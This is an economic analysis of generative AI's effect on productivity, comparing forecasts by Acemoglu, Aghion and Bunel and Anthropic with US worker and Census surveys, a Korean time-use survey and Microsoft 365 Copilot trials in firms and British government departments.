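Aghion and Bunel applied the same formula to inputs based on their own reading of the literature and got a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs. The last column below starts from Acemoglu's 0.66% and replaces his inputs one after another.

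| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year TFP gain after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of roughly 10. The first two inputs account for a factor of 6.5, and different readings of the trials account for a factor of 1.5. The forecasts would therefore still be far apart even if economists agreed on how much AI speeds up a given task.

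The 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require. This method gives much higher exposure than rating individual tasks, which produced figures of 19.9% and 18.5% in two other studies. Aghion and Bunel also treat the 60% as a share of GDP, which it is not, by assuming that exposed work is not concentrated in a few industries. If the formula should count the tasks on which AI saves time, the lower figures are closer to the right input, at least for the AI of 2023.

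Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on the second input. They start from the same 23% but assume computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, as they have recently, which raises the profitable share to about 50% within a decade. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%.

To estimate the labour saving, they include the Copilot trial and use the customer-support result after several months (about 25%) instead of the 14% from the first month. The three studies average 40%. Two of the studies used tasks set by researchers, so 40% is probably too high for ordinary work with the tools tested.

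Aghion and Bunel get a range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by using the lowest and then the highest values they consider plausible. They also use a method that compares AI with earlier technologies instead of adding up tasks. If AI raises productivity growth as much as computers did in the United States around 2000, the gain is 0.8 points a year, and if it matches electricity in Europe in the 1920s, the gain is 1.3 points. These last two figures are for labour productivity, and they depend on the assumption that AI belongs in the same class as electricity, which is much of what is disputed.

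### An estimate from conversations with Claude

Trials cover a handful of tasks, while Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) covers far more. The company sampled 100,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude and asked Claude how long a competent professional would have needed for each piece of work without AI, and how long the user had spent on it with AI. By Claude's estimates, the work would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and AI cut the time by 80%.

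The researchers matched the conversations to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation, and had Claude estimate how much of the working week each task takes. They weighted the time savings by each occupation's share of the national wage bill, and assumed no gain on tasks missing from the sample. If everyone came to use the AI of 2025 for all the tasks in the sample over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year and total factor productivity by about 1.1. Software developers account for 19% of the gain. Restaurants and construction contribute little, because few of their tasks appear in the data.

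The 80% is much larger than the savings in trials, and there are good reasons to distrust it. Claude's estimate is based only on the conversation, so it leaves out the time people spend afterwards checking a contract or rewriting a report. People also bring Claude the work they expect it to do well. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with known completion times, and they were only slightly worse than the developers' own (a rank correlation of 0.44 against 0.50). But that test covered estimates of how long work takes without AI, so it provides little evidence about the time people spend on the result after the chat.

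In January 2026 Anthropic revised its estimate of the extra growth in labour productivity to account for tasks that Claude fails. Claude succeeded at roughly two thirds of the tasks on its consumer service, by its own assessment, and the researchers multiplied the gain on each task by the success rate for that task. This lowered the estimate from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year, or to 1.0 for companies that connect Claude directly to their own software. Allowing for slower tasks that hold up the rest of a job lowered these figures again, to 0.8 and 0.6.

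According to a footnote in the same report, the January sample of a million conversations included many more rare tasks, so the researchers had to decide how often a task must appear before it counts. They chose at least 200 times because that reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points. That higher figure is not credible, because fifteen conversations in a million are thin evidence that AI could speed up a task wherever anyone does it. But the 1.8 still depends heavily on the choice of cut-off, which affects the estimate more than whether Claude succeeds at the tasks.

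### What evidence from 2026 would change

Acemoglu's estimate that 20% of tasks are exposed to AI now looks low for a ten-year forecast. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI already affected 14% of the economy's tasks in mid-2026. They base this on the tasks people use Claude for at work, and count a task as half if Claude only assists. Claude is one of several popular assistants, and AI agents can now do longer pieces of work than the models that Eloundou and colleagues considered. For 2030, the three scenarios assume 20%, 30% and 50%.

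The evidence has changed most on the share of exposed tasks for which people actually use AI. Acemoglu expected AI to affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks after ten years. By the second quarter of 2026, American workers were already using generative AI in 6.3% of their working hours, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the blog of FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service. The two percentages measure slightly different things, since a worker may use AI in an hour when it contributes little, and a firm may find that using it isn't profitable. Still, the share seems very likely to keep rising.

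Korinek and colleagues start from a much lower figure. They assume that people use AI 10% of the times they do an affected task, which together with the 14% means that AI is used in only 1.4% of the economy's work. The 10% comes from Census Bureau surveys of firms, while the 6.3% comes from workers, many of whom use AI without their employer having formally decided to adopt it. If the workers are right, those scenarios start from a figure that is too low by a factor of about four.

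The saving on labour has changed less than one might expect. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI lowers the cost of a piece of work by 26% to 36%, depending on the scenario. Acemoglu's 27% is near the bottom of that range, and Aghion and Bunel's 40% is slightly above it. Coding agents may save more. Reliability has probably improved since Anthropic made its correction, which used conversations from November 2025. Users also improve. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that people who had used Claude for longer were more likely to get a successful response.

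No evidence from 2026 gives much reason to change labour's share of cost, and changing it would make little difference. Raising it from 53.5% to 60% increases Acemoglu's total from 0.66% to 0.75%.

### From assisted hours to national growth

Economists can also estimate the total gain more directly from the surveys of workers, without exposure ratings or a guess about profitability. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey American workers every quarter and ask those who used generative AI at work in the previous week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. In the second quarter of 2026, the reported time savings equaled 2.2% of all hours worked, including the hours of people who did not use AI.

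Dividing 2.2 by 6.3 gives about 0.35 hours saved for every hour in which someone used AI. Work that would have taken an hour and 21 minutes took an hour, which is 35% more output per hour, or 26% less time. That is close to Acemoglu's 27% and well within the range of the trials. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), by the same researchers, calculated a gain of 33% per assisted hour for late 2024 and noted that this matched the average of several randomised experiments.

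The trials and the national figure are therefore consistent. An average worker with a 40-hour week uses AI for about two and a half hours and saves about 53 minutes. The gain on the assisted work is large, but AI does not affect the work done in the other 37 and a half hours.

AI's contribution to productivity growth depends on how much time savings change from year to year. If workers saved 2.2% of their hours this year and 2.2% again next year, AI would add nothing to growth in the second year, although the economy would still be better off than without it. Time savings rose from 1.6% of hours in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 0.6 points in a year and a half. If workers or their employers turned all of that extra time into output, AI added about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. It added 0.2 points if they used half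 of the time that way, and nothing if all of it went to longer breaks or a slower pace.

The result depends somewhat on the dates. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* puts the savings at 1.62% in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.16% a year later, a rise of 0.54 points. The series fell slightly in one quarter during that year, so differences of a tenth of a point are probably noise.

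The next table puts the estimates on a common basis, using a labour share of 60% to convert between output per hour and TFP.

| Estimate | Output per hour, points a year | TFP, points a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 1.1 | 0.68 |
| Anthropic, first estimate | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, corrected for failures | 1.0–1.2 | 0.6–0.7 |
| US survey, all saved time becomes output | 0.4 | 0.24 |
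| US survey, half becomes output | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| US survey, none becomes output | 0 | 0 |

The survey figures cover a year and a half that has already happened, while the others are forecast averages for a decade in which use may speed up, so a low figure now does not refute a high forecast. The survey is harder to reconcile with Acemoglu's low forecast. Time savings of 2.2% correspond to a TFP gain of about 1.3% so far, twice what he expected over ten years. Even if only half the saved time has become output, the gain already equals his ten-year total. His forecast can be right only if workers greatly overestimate their savings, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, or if most of the saved time does not become output.

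The 0.4 is a rough figure for other reasons too. It assumes that capital keeps pace with the extra work. If firms add no equipment, the increase in output per hour is closer to the 0.24 in the TFP column. The figure also leaves out what employers pay for AI tools. But it may be too low in one respect, because the highest answer in the survey is "more than 4" hours a week, which groups someone who saves five hours with someone who saves twenty. As agents improve, more of the gain will go unmeasured because of that limit.

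The calculation so far gives every hour the same weight, but an hour that an employer pays $60 for adds about three times as much to GDP as one that costs $20, on the usual assumption that pay reflects what the worker produces. AI saves more time in well-paid work. In the first quarter of 2026, Bick and colleagues found time savings of 3.2% in business and financial occupations and 1.4% in "other services", a group of industries that includes hairdressers and laundries. If an economy had only these two groups, each working half the hours, at $60 and $20 an hour, the simple average of the savings would be 2.3%, but the average weighted by pay would be 2.75%, about a fifth more. A similar adjustment to the real figures would raise the 0.4 to nearly 0.5.

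The recent increase in total time saved came entirely from people using AI for more of their working hours. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, assisted hours rose from 4.1% to 6.3% of all hours worked, while the time saved per assisted hour fell from about 0.39 to 0.35 hours. That fall is surprising because models improved greatly over the period. Perhaps newer users do work less suited to AI, or the cap on answers hides the largest savings.

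In the 2024 data, too, occupations that used AI more saved less time per hour of use. Computer and mathematical workers used AI for nearly 12% of their work hours and saved 2.5% of their time, while personal-service workers used it for 1.3% and saved 0.4%. Across occupations, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of hours spent using AI was associated with only a 1.7-point increase in the share of time saved, according to the St. Louis Fed, which has since revised these early figures.

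If each assisted hour saves 0.35 hours and all the saved time is turned into output, the assisted share of work hours would have to rise by almost three percentage points a year to add one percentage point a year to output per hour. That share has been rising by about one and a half points a year. If additional assisted hours save only 0.17 hours each, as the comparison between occupations suggests, the share would have to rise by almost six points a year.

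## How widely and how intensively generative AI is used at work

Americans used generative AI in 6.3% of their work hours in mid-2026, while half of all businesses reportedly pay for AI and nearly half of workers reportedly use it. These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose an economy has ten firms, one with 910 employees and nine with 10 employees each. Only the large firm uses AI, and 400 of its employees each use it for 6 hours of a 40-hour week. Then 10% of firms use AI, 40% of workers use it, and they use it in 6% of all work hours.

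Of the three measures, the share of work hours spent using generative AI is most closely related to productivity, because an employee who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user but saves almost no time.

### What the surveys count

The Census Bureau measures how many firms use AI through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau sends the questionnaire to each of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample every twelve weeks. As Allen (2026) explains in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, it used to ask whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. Just under 10% answered yes in September 2025. In November the Bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the share rose to about 17%. A bakery that used ChatGPT only to write its adverts could have correctly answered no in September and yes in November.

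The Census Bureau changed the question again in October 2026 because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains in brackets that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new wording seems to have made little difference. According to the Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 24.6% of businesses used AI in the last survey with the old wording, 24.2% in the first with the new wording, and 25.0% in the next, which covered the two weeks to 1 November. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 20–23% of businesses surveyed between December and May expected to be using AI within six months, so adoption has run slightly ahead of their plans.

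In their Real-Time Population Survey, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask workers about their use of generative AI. The survey, which also produced the figures on time savings, collects answers online from about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 each quarter. The researchers give examples of generative AI, such as ChatGPT, and ask those with a job, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In the second quarter of 2026, 45.2% said yes, up from 31.0% at the end of 2024, according to their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. They also ask whether people used it in the past week, and for how long.

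The participants belong to a commercial panel of paid volunteers, who may be more comfortable with computers than most people. The economists weight the answers to match the government's household survey and so correct for differences from the general population. Their results for hours, earnings and working from home, which they did not use in the weighting, are close to the official ones. Their estimate of ChatGPT use also agrees with that of a survey that recruited people from a random sample of addresses and included those without internet access.

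### Why the figures differ

The Census figure is lower, even though it covers all kinds of AI and not only generative AI, because the Bureau gives every firm equal weight and most firms are tiny. Firms with 250 or more employees make up only 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce, according to Allen, and they are the most likely to use AI. In the twelve weeks to 4 October 2026, an average of 40.7% of them used it, compared with 21–24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees, according to Willison's averages.

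The Bureau's researchers also weighted firms by their number of employees, which raised the share using AI from 18% to 32%. These figures come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which used a longer questionnaire that about 117,000 businesses answered between November 2025 and early 2026. The response rate was only about 10%.

Surveys of executives produce much higher figures. In November 2025 the Atlanta Fed gave senior executives a list of AI technologies, from text generation to robotics, and asked which ones their firm used. It estimated that 78% of the workforce worked for firms that used at least one. The Census Bureau's figure is 18%, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Allen thinks the greater weight of large firms accounts for a considerable part of the gap between 78% and 18%, but roughly three quarters of it must have other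 causes. A list of technologies probably reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget. Allen points out that executives may also feel pressure to present their firm as an AI user. Some people who answer the Census Bureau's survey may not know what colleagues in other departments do.

Many firms can adopt AI and still use it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

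The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, based on payment records from Ramp, a corporate-card company. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the exact figure as 55.9% and describes the sample as more than 85,000 businesses whose transactions Ramp can observe. These firms are not a random sample of American businesses, so the Census Bureau's 25.0% is the better national estimate.

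| Measure | Latest value | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms using AI (Census Bureau) | 25.0% | two weeks to 1 November 2026 |
| Firms using AI, weighted by employment (Census Bureau) | 32% | November 2025–January 2026 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job (Bick and colleagues) | 45.2% | second quarter of 2026 |
| Workers who used it in the past week (Bick and colleagues) | 39.2% | second quarter of 2026 |
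| Work hours assisted by generative AI (Bick and colleagues) | 6.3% | second quarter of 2026 |

Active users had help from AI in about 16% of their own work hours (6.3% divided by 39.2%), or six and a half hours of a 40-hour week, assuming that they work average hours. The share was also about 16% in late 2024, so nearly all the growth in assisted hours since then came from more people using AI. The FRED Blog instead interprets the data as a sign that existing users are relying on AI more heavily. That could still be true if new users start with very light use and pull down the average. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week.

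### Occupations and tasks

In August 2025 the economists also began asking what people use AI for. The government's list of about 2,000 detailed work activities is too long for a questionnaire, so they show each worker the ten most important tasks in his or her occupation and ask which ones the worker does and which of those AI regularly helps with. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report the answers of nearly 14,000 workers from four surveys up to May 2026.

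Researchers have called adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the workers who perform them. The highest rates are for reading documents to find technical information (61%), preparing research reports (61%) and analysing data for trends (58%). No one in the sample reported using AI for driving trucks, taking biological specimens from patients or telling customers what is on the menu.

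Rates of AI use are higher for occupations than for individual tasks because people in the same occupation use AI for different tasks. If four of ten analysts use it to write reports and another four to clean data, 80% of the analysts use AI, but the rate for each task is only 40%. The occupation with the highest rate is computer and information research scientists, at 87%, compared with 5% for animal caretakers. Some of these estimates are based on as few as 20 people, which gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The more surprising estimates, such as 61% for construction equipment operators, therefore call for some caution.

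These results also cast doubt on estimates, such as Anthropic's, that use chat records to infer which jobs AI affects. A company that classifies chats can see that someone is editing a document, but usually can't tell whether that person is a lawyer or a marketing manager. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which the government lists that task. In chat data, the ten most common tasks account for 46–61% of all use, compared with 22% in the survey.

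Exposure scores, which estimate how many of an occupation's tasks AI could help with, predict differences in AI use between occupations fairly well. The best of the six that Bick and colleagues tested explains 53% of the variation. For tasks, the best score explains 44%. Other scores explain much less, including the most cautious version of the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which explains less than 5% of the variation between occupations.

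The scores are far worse at predicting whether a particular person uses AI. Even someone's exact occupation explains less than 18% of the variation between workers, and the better exposure scores explain 8–9%. Age, education, race and sex add little. Differences between people who do the same tasks matter more, with some using AI for most of their work and others for almost none of it. A forecast that assumes workers use AI for every exposed task leaves out these differences.

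### Industries, and where the time savings are

Workers and firms give similar rankings of industries, although the levels differ. The next table uses Allen's figures for the end of 2025.

| Industry | Workers using generative AI | Firms using AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | 70% | 37% |
| Finance | 63% | 30% |
| Professional services | 62% | 33% |
| Real estate and rental | 58% | 24% |
| Wholesale trade | 48% | 13% |
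| Hotels and restaurants | 21% | 8% |

The pattern in Europe is similar. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares workers' answers with the share of firms using AI across 303 country-industry pairs and finds a correlation of 0.86.

Workers save the most time with generative AI in industries and occupations that deal mostly with text, data and code. In the information industry, which includes publishing, software, film and telecommunications, workers saved 4.1% of their hours in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 2.2% nationally, according to Bick and colleagues. But that industry employs only about 2% of American workers, so doubling its savings would raise the national figure only to about 2.3%. The effect on output would be somewhat greater, because the industry's share of GDP is larger than its share of employment. By contrast, hotels and restaurants are the country's fourth-largest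 employer, but only a fifth of their workers use AI.

Bick and colleagues found that the time saved with generative AI by people in business and financial occupations, such as accountants and analysts, rose from 1.5% of work hours in early 2025 to 3.2% a year later. They ask about time saved over the whole working week, not on each task, so these figures don't show how much was saved on research reports or data analysis. The high rates of use suggest that such tasks account for much of the total.

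### Why people don't use AI where it could help

Bick and colleagues assume that workers use AI for a task when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, including the effort of learning and the risk of getting into trouble. They used exposure scores to predict how often AI would be used in each occupation and for each task, then compared the predictions with actual use to find where the drawbacks might be large. They did not ask non-users for their reasons, so the explanations for the gaps between predicted and actual use are plausible guesses.

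| Occupation or task | Predicted use | Actual use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Prescribing treatments or devices | 26% | 5% |
| Checking documents for accuracy or compliance | 28% | 8% |
| Estimating project costs | 28% | 11% |
| Researching laws and precedents | 28% | 50% |

Confidentiality can stop people from using AI. A chatbot can summarise a long patient history well, but a medical secretary who pastes one into a public service risks breaching privacy rules. Medical secretaries use AI much less than predicted, as do tellers and insurance clerks, who also handle records that their employers want to protect.

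Legal liability matters when someone acts on an AI tool's answer. A doctor who prescribes the wrong dose is responsible even if an AI tool suggested it, so she has to work through the case herself and saves little time. Lawyers are also liable for their mistakes, yet half of the people who research laws and precedents use AI for it. This may be because a lawyer can look up a case before citing it, while a doctor often cannot check a diagnosis as quickly.

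Regulation can have a similar effect by requiring a licensed person to make a decision. Actual use for ordering medical tests is 14%, half the predicted rate. Even so, 25.3% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in the latest Census survey, slightly more than the national average. A clinic can use AI for appointment reminders or job adverts without using it for prescriptions.

A general chatbot also lacks a company's internal data. A builder pricing a renovation needs to know what similar jobs cost last year, what the usual supplier charges and which crew is free in March. Without those records, the chatbot can give only a generic estimate. This may be why people rarely use AI to estimate project costs, although they often use it to evaluate whether a project is feasible (50%), which depends less on the firm's own prices.

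AI's unreliability matters most in tasks meant to catch errors. If an employee has to reread a contract to make sure the AI missed nothing, the AI has saved no time. Only 8% of people who check documents for accuracy or compliance use AI to do it. Code is easier to check because programmers can test it, but those in METR's first trial still rejected most of the AI's suggestions.

There is better evidence that a lack of training, or at least of practice, limits use. Among current users, those who had already used AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs, out of an average of 4.7 tasks performed. People who are keen on AI probably start earlier, which could explain the difference even if practice had no effect. Bick and colleagues therefore also looked at people whose other tasks happen to be ones for which AI is popular. Comparing workers within broad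 occupational groups, they estimated that using AI for 10 percentage points more of one's other tasks raises the chance of using it for a given task by about 5 percentage points. If that is right, use should keep spreading within jobs as people gain experience, even if the models stop improving.

To practice with AI, workers must also be allowed to use it. A bank decides which programs its tellers may open, while a chief executive can try new tools freely. Bick and colleagues note that people in jobs with more autonomy, including special education teachers and computer repairers, tend to use AI more than predicted. Tellers have little autonomy but also handle confidential records, so it is hard to know which limits their use of AI.

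For a firm, the main difference between trying AI and relying on it is often the cost of integration. Anyone can draft an advert in a chatbot, but letting AI reorder stock means connecting it to the inventory system, testing it and deciding who fixes its mistakes. Reorganising the work around AI adds to the cost. Among firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, while production, distribution and purchasing are among the least common uses, according to Bonney and colleagues. Most use it in three or fewer business functions. Small firms are at a disadvantage because much of the cost of integration is the same for them as for large ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that in a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said their organisations were scaling up AI agents,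 compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

### Unapproved and unnoticed use

Many employees start using AI before their employer adopts it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function. Someone at the firm reported this informal use to the Census Bureau, so it was not secret.

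Secret use is harder to measure. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* mentions a news report that nearly half of American employees use banned AI tools, but the figure is weak evidence unless we know whom the original survey covered and what it counted as banned. Allen doubts that secret use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because so many executives now report AI use at their firms. Asking workers directly should capture more secret use, although workers who are breaking a company rule may not admit it.

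Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Low Barriers, High Stakes* that informal use can be widespread without raising productivity much if firms do not invest in AI and integrate it into their work. An employee who informally uses AI to finish a report in half the time has good reason not to tell her manager, who then cannot give her more work or teach her method to others.

People may also use AI without realising it. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as a lower bound. Someone whose email program suggests the end of a sentence, for example, may not think of it as generative AI. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a 2024 study in which about 99% of Americans used a product with AI features every week but only 36% realised it. Those products included navigation apps, so the figure is weak evidence about generative AI at work, but it suggests that people often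 don't notice AI built into other software.

Worker surveys are worst at measuring AI that runs without a user. Suppose an insurer's software sends every claim to a language model, which fills in a form that clerks used to complete. No clerk has used AI, so the survey records no assisted hours and no time saved, even if the insurer now pays for fewer hours. The Census Bureau can record the insurer as an AI user, but its yes-or-no question doesn't measure how many claims the model handles. A count of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and AI companies usually charge for, would include automated use. Allen suggests that a few activities, such as software engineering, might account for enough token volume to justify the current investment in AI, but researchers have only begun to study it.

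## What happens to the working time that is saved

People can use saved time in many ways, and only some of those uses raise output per hour. Suppose an analyst writes ten market reports in a 40-hour week, and an AI tool lets her write them in 36 hours. The table shows how her output per hour would change with different uses of the four hours saved.

| Use of the four hours | Reports | Recorded hours | Output per hour |
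| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More reports | 11.1 | 40 | +11% |
| Fewer paid hours | 10 | 36 | +11% |
| Better reports | 10 | 40 | no change, unless statisticians count the higher quality as extra output |
| Other tasks | 10 | 40 | higher only if those tasks add to what her firm sells |
| Checking the AI's work | 10 | 40 | no change |
| Rest at work | 10 | 40 | no change |

The effect on sales depends on what the "other tasks" are. If a salaried analyst uses the saved time to help a colleague win a client, her firm's sales rise soon afterwards. If she takes a training course, sales might rise the next year, and if she makes a slide deck that nobody asked for, they won't rise at all. If she goes home early instead, the statistics may not show fewer hours worked, because she still gets her full salary.

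### A Korean survey of time and output

Most surveys ask workers how much time AI saves them but not how much they produce. Suh and Oh (2026) asked about both in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. In May and June 2025 they surveyed 5,512 Korean workers online and weighted the answers to match the workforce. Both are economists at the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, which funded the work.

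Respondents chose their main tasks from a list for their occupation and said how AI had changed the weekly hours each one took. They also rated their current output on each task on a scale where 100 was their output before they used AI. Someone who now writes six reports instead of five would answer 120.

Among people who had used AI for work in the previous week, working time fell by 3.8% on average. Across all workers, including non-users, it fell by 1.4%. About half of the users saved little or no time, while a small group saved more than 20%. A single task accounted for about 70% of the time a typical user saved.

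The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suh and Oh still found no relationship after allowing for occupation, industry, age and education. They conclude that workers take the gain mainly as leisure on the job. The share of work time that users spent on breaks and idling rose by 1.3 percentage points. People who saved more time also reported a larger rise in job satisfaction, even among those whose output had changed by the same amount.

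Average output could have risen even with a correlation near zero. If AI had raised everyone's output by 10%, whether they saved one hour or five, the correlation would be zero. Workers can also trade some extra output for saved time. The analyst who now writes 11 reports in 40 hours might report higher output and no time saved, while a colleague who writes 10 and then rests would report time saved and no extra output. In a workforce with both kinds of people, the correlation could be zero or even negative although AI had made all of them more productive.

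The answers are also imprecise, because people had to remember how much they produced before they used AI, often in jobs where output is hard to count. Random errors in either answer push the correlation towards zero. More than a third of users (36.1%) said their output had fallen, though some of them may have misunderstood the question. Of those who reported a fall, 40.4% said they were not yet used to AI, and Suh and Oh expect output to rise as people gain experience.

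Leisure also does not account for all the time saved. If users had spent all of it resting, the share of their work time spent resting should have risen by two or three percentage points, but it rose by only 1.3. Some may have gone home earlier, or the two measures may not match. The survey is good evidence that people use part of the saved time to rest, but much weaker evidence that they produce no more than before.

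### Email, documents and meetings

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used software records instead of people's memories. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 office workers and gave a random half of them Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting programs. (GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant, is a different product.) Microsoft ran the experiment and employs three of the four authors.

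Before the experiment, participants spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours. That 1.3-hour average includes many people who seldom opened Copilot, and Dillon and colleagues estimate that those who used it in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31%. These regular users replied to about as many email conversations as before. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, reports a smaller saving for time spent reading email alone, which fell by 18%, or a little over half an hour a week, among Copilot users.

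The effects on other work were smaller or absent:

- **Documents.** Regular users finished documents somewhat faster, but the only statistically significant gain was for documents written with colleagues, which they completed about 25% sooner. The total number of documents they completed did not change significantly.
- **Meetings.** People used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else, mostly for summaries and notes, yet spent as much time in meetings as before.

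Dillon and colleagues think this is because workers can on their own change how they handle email, whereas shortening a meeting requires everyone's agreement. Few participants had many close colleagues with Copilot. Those with more such colleagues showed no clearly different pattern, but even in that group, most close colleagues didn't have it.

It is unclear what regular users did with the 3.6 hours. They did not spend significantly more time in meetings or in Word. They gained about four hours a week of "concentration time", which the researchers define as periods of at least half an hour in the working day without email. Such a period could count whether the person spent it on a difficult forecast or on a walk. Regular users also spent about 50 minutes less each week on email outside working hours. If that work was unpaid, the employer's payroll would not show the reduction, although a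 household survey might.

The experiment shows convincingly that Copilot saved time on email, but the researchers did not measure productivity directly. They also tested an early version of Copilot in its first year, when few firms had planned how to use it.

### British civil servants

The British government gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for the last three months of 2024. Towards the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey in which they chose a range for the time Copilot saved them each day. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the Government Digital Service used the midpoints of these ranges to calculate an average saving of 26 minutes, or about 6% of a normal working day. The trial had no comparison group, and the Government Digital Service said it could not identify how people had spent the saved time. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, nevertheless described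 the result on its website as a "significant productivity boost".

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, examined its own pilot more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For one week, 300 staff kept a diary of everything they used Copilot for and estimated how long each task would have taken without it. If staff said they had not used the result, or would not have done the task without Copilot, the analysts counted the time spent as a loss. This greatly reduced the estimated savings on some tasks.

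| Task | Hours saved, as first estimated | Hours saved, after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The adjustment understates Copilot's value when an extra task is worth doing, but it is a better measure of how much time Copilot freed for other work. If an official spends half an hour making a picture for a briefing that would otherwise have had none, they have half an hour less for everything else, however long the picture would have taken by hand.

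The department also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarised reports more accurately and took 13 minutes, compared with 42 for those without. They also made slides faster, in 11 minutes compared with 18, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while those without Copilot scored 5. The groups are far too small to give reliable averages, but the slide task shows that people can save time and produce worse work.

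The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. This finding is easy to overstate, because measuring productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it. Six colleagues without Copilot noticed no improvement in the work of those who had it, but so few people could easily miss a small gain. Some Copilot users said they spent the saved time on policy work, others on training or a lunchtime walk.

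In *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions compared answers from 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without it, and estimated that Copilot saved an average of 19 minutes a day on each of eight routine tasks. The estimates ranged from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 minutes for finding information. The 19 minutes isn't comparable with the 26 minutes from the cross-government trial because it is an average per task, not a total. The eight estimates add up to more than two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe when only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour.

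The estimate also depends heavily on an adjustment for interest in AI, which raised it from 10–12 minutes to 19. The analysts argue that, without Copilot, people who are keen on AI would spend longer than others on these tasks, so a simple comparison understates the benefit. But they measured interest after people had used Copilot, which may have changed it. Managers and colleagues had also influenced who got a licence.

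Among the British staff who said how they used the saved time, 89% moved some of it to other work tasks, and about 60% used some to improve quality or plan ahead. People could give several answers and did not say how many minutes went to each. The Korean workers seem to have rested more, but the British staff were answering their own employer about a tool that most of them wanted to keep, so they were unlikely to emphasise longer breaks.

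### Checking and redoing AI output

Checking AI's output can use up much of the time it saves. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, people spent less time checking about half of the emails they wrote with Copilot than they would have without it, but more time checking 30% of the presentations. Some staff at the Department for Work and Pensions said that checking took up all the time they had saved.

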